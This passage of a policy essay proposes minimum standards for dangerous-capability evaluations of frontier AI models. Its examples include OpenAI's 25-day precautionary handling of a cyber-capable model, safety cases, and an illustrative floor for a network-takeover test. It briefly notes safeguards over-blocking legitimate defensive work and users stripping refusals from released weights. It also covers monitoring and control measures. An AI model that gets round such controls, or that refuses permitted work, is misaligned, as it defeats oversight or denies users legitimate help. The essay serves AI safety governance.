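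Who sets the floor also matters. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. An authority run by developers could choose a minimum that their tests already meet. Even a low floor would improve on tests with five attempts, but good evaluators might then have trouble persuading a developer to pay for more than the minimum.

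A floor would burden small evaluators most. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, so losing even a few would matter. Developers would also lose some good models. In another of Pollanen's examples, bad candidates outnumber good ones by 100 to 1, and the developer releases only models that pass every test and wants 99% of those to be good. Eight independent tests are enough and keep 66% of the good models, but if the tests have a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 5,182 of them and keeps fewer than 10%.

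A regulator could reduce these costs by funding the tests and by requiring them only for models that are plausibly close to a dangerous threshold. It should also ask for tests that err in different ways before adding more of the same kind. If errors are independent, letting models fail a few tests allows most good models through. In Pollanen's example, requiring 15 passes out of 20 approves nearly all of them. This works only when all the tests measure the same thing, so a developer couldn't use a good cybersecurity result to excuse a failed biology test.

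A small developer could also skip an expensive test and protect its model as though it were dangerous. Whether the law should allow this depends on what happens when an evaluation falls below its floor.

### When an evaluation misses its floor

Suppose 100 models come up for release with evaluations that missed the floor. Unknown to anyone, 20 have the dangerous capability.

| Rule | The 20 dangerous models | The 80 harmless models | Closest proposal or practice |
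|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator blocks release | Held back | Held back | Barnett and Thiergart |
| The result is inconclusive, and the developer adds safeguards | Released with safeguards | Released with the same safeguards | OpenAI's treatment of Astra |
| The developer discloses the shortfall | Released without extra safeguards | Released without extra safeguards | Reporting guides |

Blocking deployment gives developers the strongest reason to pay for good tests. Barnett and Thiergart go further and would stop the development of high-risk systems, as well as some releases, if developers can't justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They also believe many of those assumptions can't be justified well at present, so their rule could halt much of today's work on advanced AI. People who expect a catastrophe may accept that, but the rule would be hard to get through a legislature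 as a technical standard for tests.

Disclosure is the least burdensome option, but it leaves all 20 dangerous models without extra protection unless a reader persuades the developer to act. Requiring safeguards avoids both extremes only if the safeguards work. Kaur's method of weighing mistakes, which compares the harm of an unsafe release with the harm of a delay, shows how effective they must be. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, a regulator should block any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm raise that cut-off to about 9%, so the regulator should still block these 100 models, each of which has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the safeguards prevent 99%, the cut-off is 50%, and release becomes the better choice. The calculation ignores the burden safeguards place on users.

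Inconclusive evaluations should therefore block the deployment of some models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor users or stop them from removing the model's refusals. Safeguards added at release are also too late if the danger arises while the developer is using the model internally. For this reason, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

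### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI applied a version of the safeguards rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The evaluation had met every published floor. OpenAI was uncertain because Astra had performed too well to be cleared but had not yet done enough to be classified as Critical.

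Before it had a final answer, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, monitored all uses of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new security rules. It also planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

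The precautions delayed work and required extra computing power. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed the Hugging Face attack, so the pause should not be attributed entirely to the uncertainty about Astra.

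The uncertainty lasted 25 days. OpenAI ran the new test on recent flaws and also had experts direct Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI reports that the model found unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a file. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it two days later, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

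The precaution was justified in this case because the model did have the capability. One correct warning is weak evidence of how often such warnings will be right, but the case shows that a developer can treat an unsettled result as a positive one without abandoning the release. The most useful work in those 25 days was improving the tests, which a disclosure rule alone would not have required.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection might catch the remaining 8.5%, but a regulator would need a minimum standard for testing safeguards too.

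The main weakness of the August decision as a model for regulation is that OpenAI made every judgement itself. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement what result would have ruled out Critical. Without such a standard, a developer under commercial pressure could repeat its tests until one gave a reassuring result, then lift the precautions. A law could let a model leave the inconclusive category only if the evaluator finds the capability or a test that meets the floor fails to find it. Until then, the developer would keep the safeguards for the higher level. Pollanen similarly recommends that if no available set of release tests meets the target, the developer should say so and not treat the strictest set it has as good enough.

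### Could something else replace a floor?

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. For an existing model, the developer would have to argue that its evaluators considered every relevant threat, that a model which fails the stand-in tasks can't do the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators got the model to perform well enough. Predicting the danger of future models requires further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough to act on.

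This would be demanding if applied to Astra's biology tests. OpenAI would have to explain why a model that scores below 0.600 at predicting how virus shells package can't help an expert create a new threat. That explanation needs expert review, because no number of attempts could settle the question. But Barnett and Thiergart don't define an adequate justification, so reviewers could disagree about what counts as one, as laboratories do under the Common Criteria. The proposal would work better with a floor, which would give reviewers a fixed standard for part of the argument, such as how many failed attempts a claim of inability needs.

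A safety case is broader than a performance floor. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and recommends it for both companies' own rules and government regulation. British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. For AI, a safety case might combine capability tests with evidence about security, monitoring and how the developer trained the model.

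OpenAI has started to use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any reinforcement-learning run on the most advanced models. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". According to 卜's Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines have a member of another team write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and they allow each senior reviewer to veto the run. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as one of the company's new processes and acknowledged that the new requirements slow releases.

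Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that AI researchers often misuse them. They say that too many AI safety cases are based on the developer finding nothing wrong just before release. Engineers justify calling an aircraft engine safe by pointing to decisions they made throughout its design, not merely to test flights that didn't crash, and they keep updating the case after the engine enters service. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because writing safety cases makes people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk from the start.

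They also object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, since each case should suit its own system. That objection has less force against a floor for a single piece of evidence. A case that a model is safe because it runs only in a sealed environment would need no capability floor. But if the case claims that the model can't break into a network, someone has to decide how many failed attempts support the claim. Collecting several kinds of evidence doesn't remove the problem, because a dozen tests that share the same weakness may be much less convincing than they look, as Pollanen's calculations show.

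Reporting rules can't replace a floor for the gravest risks, but they are needed to enforce one, because an inspector has to know what the evaluator did. Kaur's reporting template adds the method's detection rate on a reference model and its false-alarm rate on an acceptable one, both of which most disclosures lack. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never report the detection rate. For risks too rare for any practical test, the template would have the developer state that clean results can't establish safety and name the other evidence it relies on, which is more honest than setting a floor that nobody can meet.

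### An illustrative floor for a hacking test

The following floor is an illustration, not an existing or proposed standard. It would let an evaluator state that a particular version of a model takes over a simulated company network, similar to AISI's "The Last Ones", in fewer than 5% of attempts. For simplicity, it covers one network, but a real floor would need several.

| Part | Requirement | Could evaluators meet it today? |
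|---|---|---|
| Detection limit | A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has at least a 95% chance of succeeding once | Yes |
| Number of runs | 59 independent attempts, all failures; one success flags the model | Yes, for up to $29,500 |
| Elicitation | A version with few refusals; the better of two harnesses, chosen on a practice network; at least 100 million tokens per attempt, and more if the model is still improving at the end | Mostly, if the developer cooperates |
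| Control | A model known to succeed in about 30% of attempts succeeds at least once in ten with the same tools and budget | Only with access to such a model |
| Reference models | The evaluator flags at least eight of nine secret, independent models with the skill | No |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the model changes or a better harness appears | Yes, but replacing the network is harder |
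| If any part fails | The result is inconclusive, and the developer applies the safeguards for a dangerous model | Yes, if the developer keeps control of the model |

The control protects against a broken set-up. If the evaluator's software deletes information that the attack needs, the control model will probably fail too, and the evaluator will know not to trust the clean result. A sound set-up would fail this check by chance about 3% of the time. A control that almost always succeeds would rarely fail by chance, but it might also succeed in a poor set-up that hides a weaker model's ability. Ten attempts would cost at most $5,000. Access is a harder problem than cost, because a company may not want a rival's evaluator to run its best hacking model without restrictions.

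AISI's published results show how demanding even the simple parts are. The evaluator would flag Claude Mythos Preview, but the results for every model that failed would remain inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, would have to fail 49 more attempts, at a cost of about $24,500, before the evaluator could clear it. The results are still useful for comparing models, and AISI wasn't trying to certify that any of them lacked the capability. But a developer couldn't cite the results as proof that its model lacks it.

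The budget rule would probably make more evaluations inconclusive. If a failing model was still improving at 100 million tokens, as Mythos Preview was, the evaluator would have to raise the budget and start the count again. An evaluator with four days of access might not finish.

A regulator could adopt everything except the blind reference models now, and add those as examiners build them. Until then, a pass would show that the evaluator made enough attempts with a working set-up, but not that the evaluation catches 90% of capable models, and the certificate should say so. The 5% limit is also lenient. Someone who spent $10,000 on 20 attempts with a model at the limit would have a 64% chance of taking over the network. Lowering the limit to 1% would reduce that chance to 18%, but clearing a model would then cost about five times as much.
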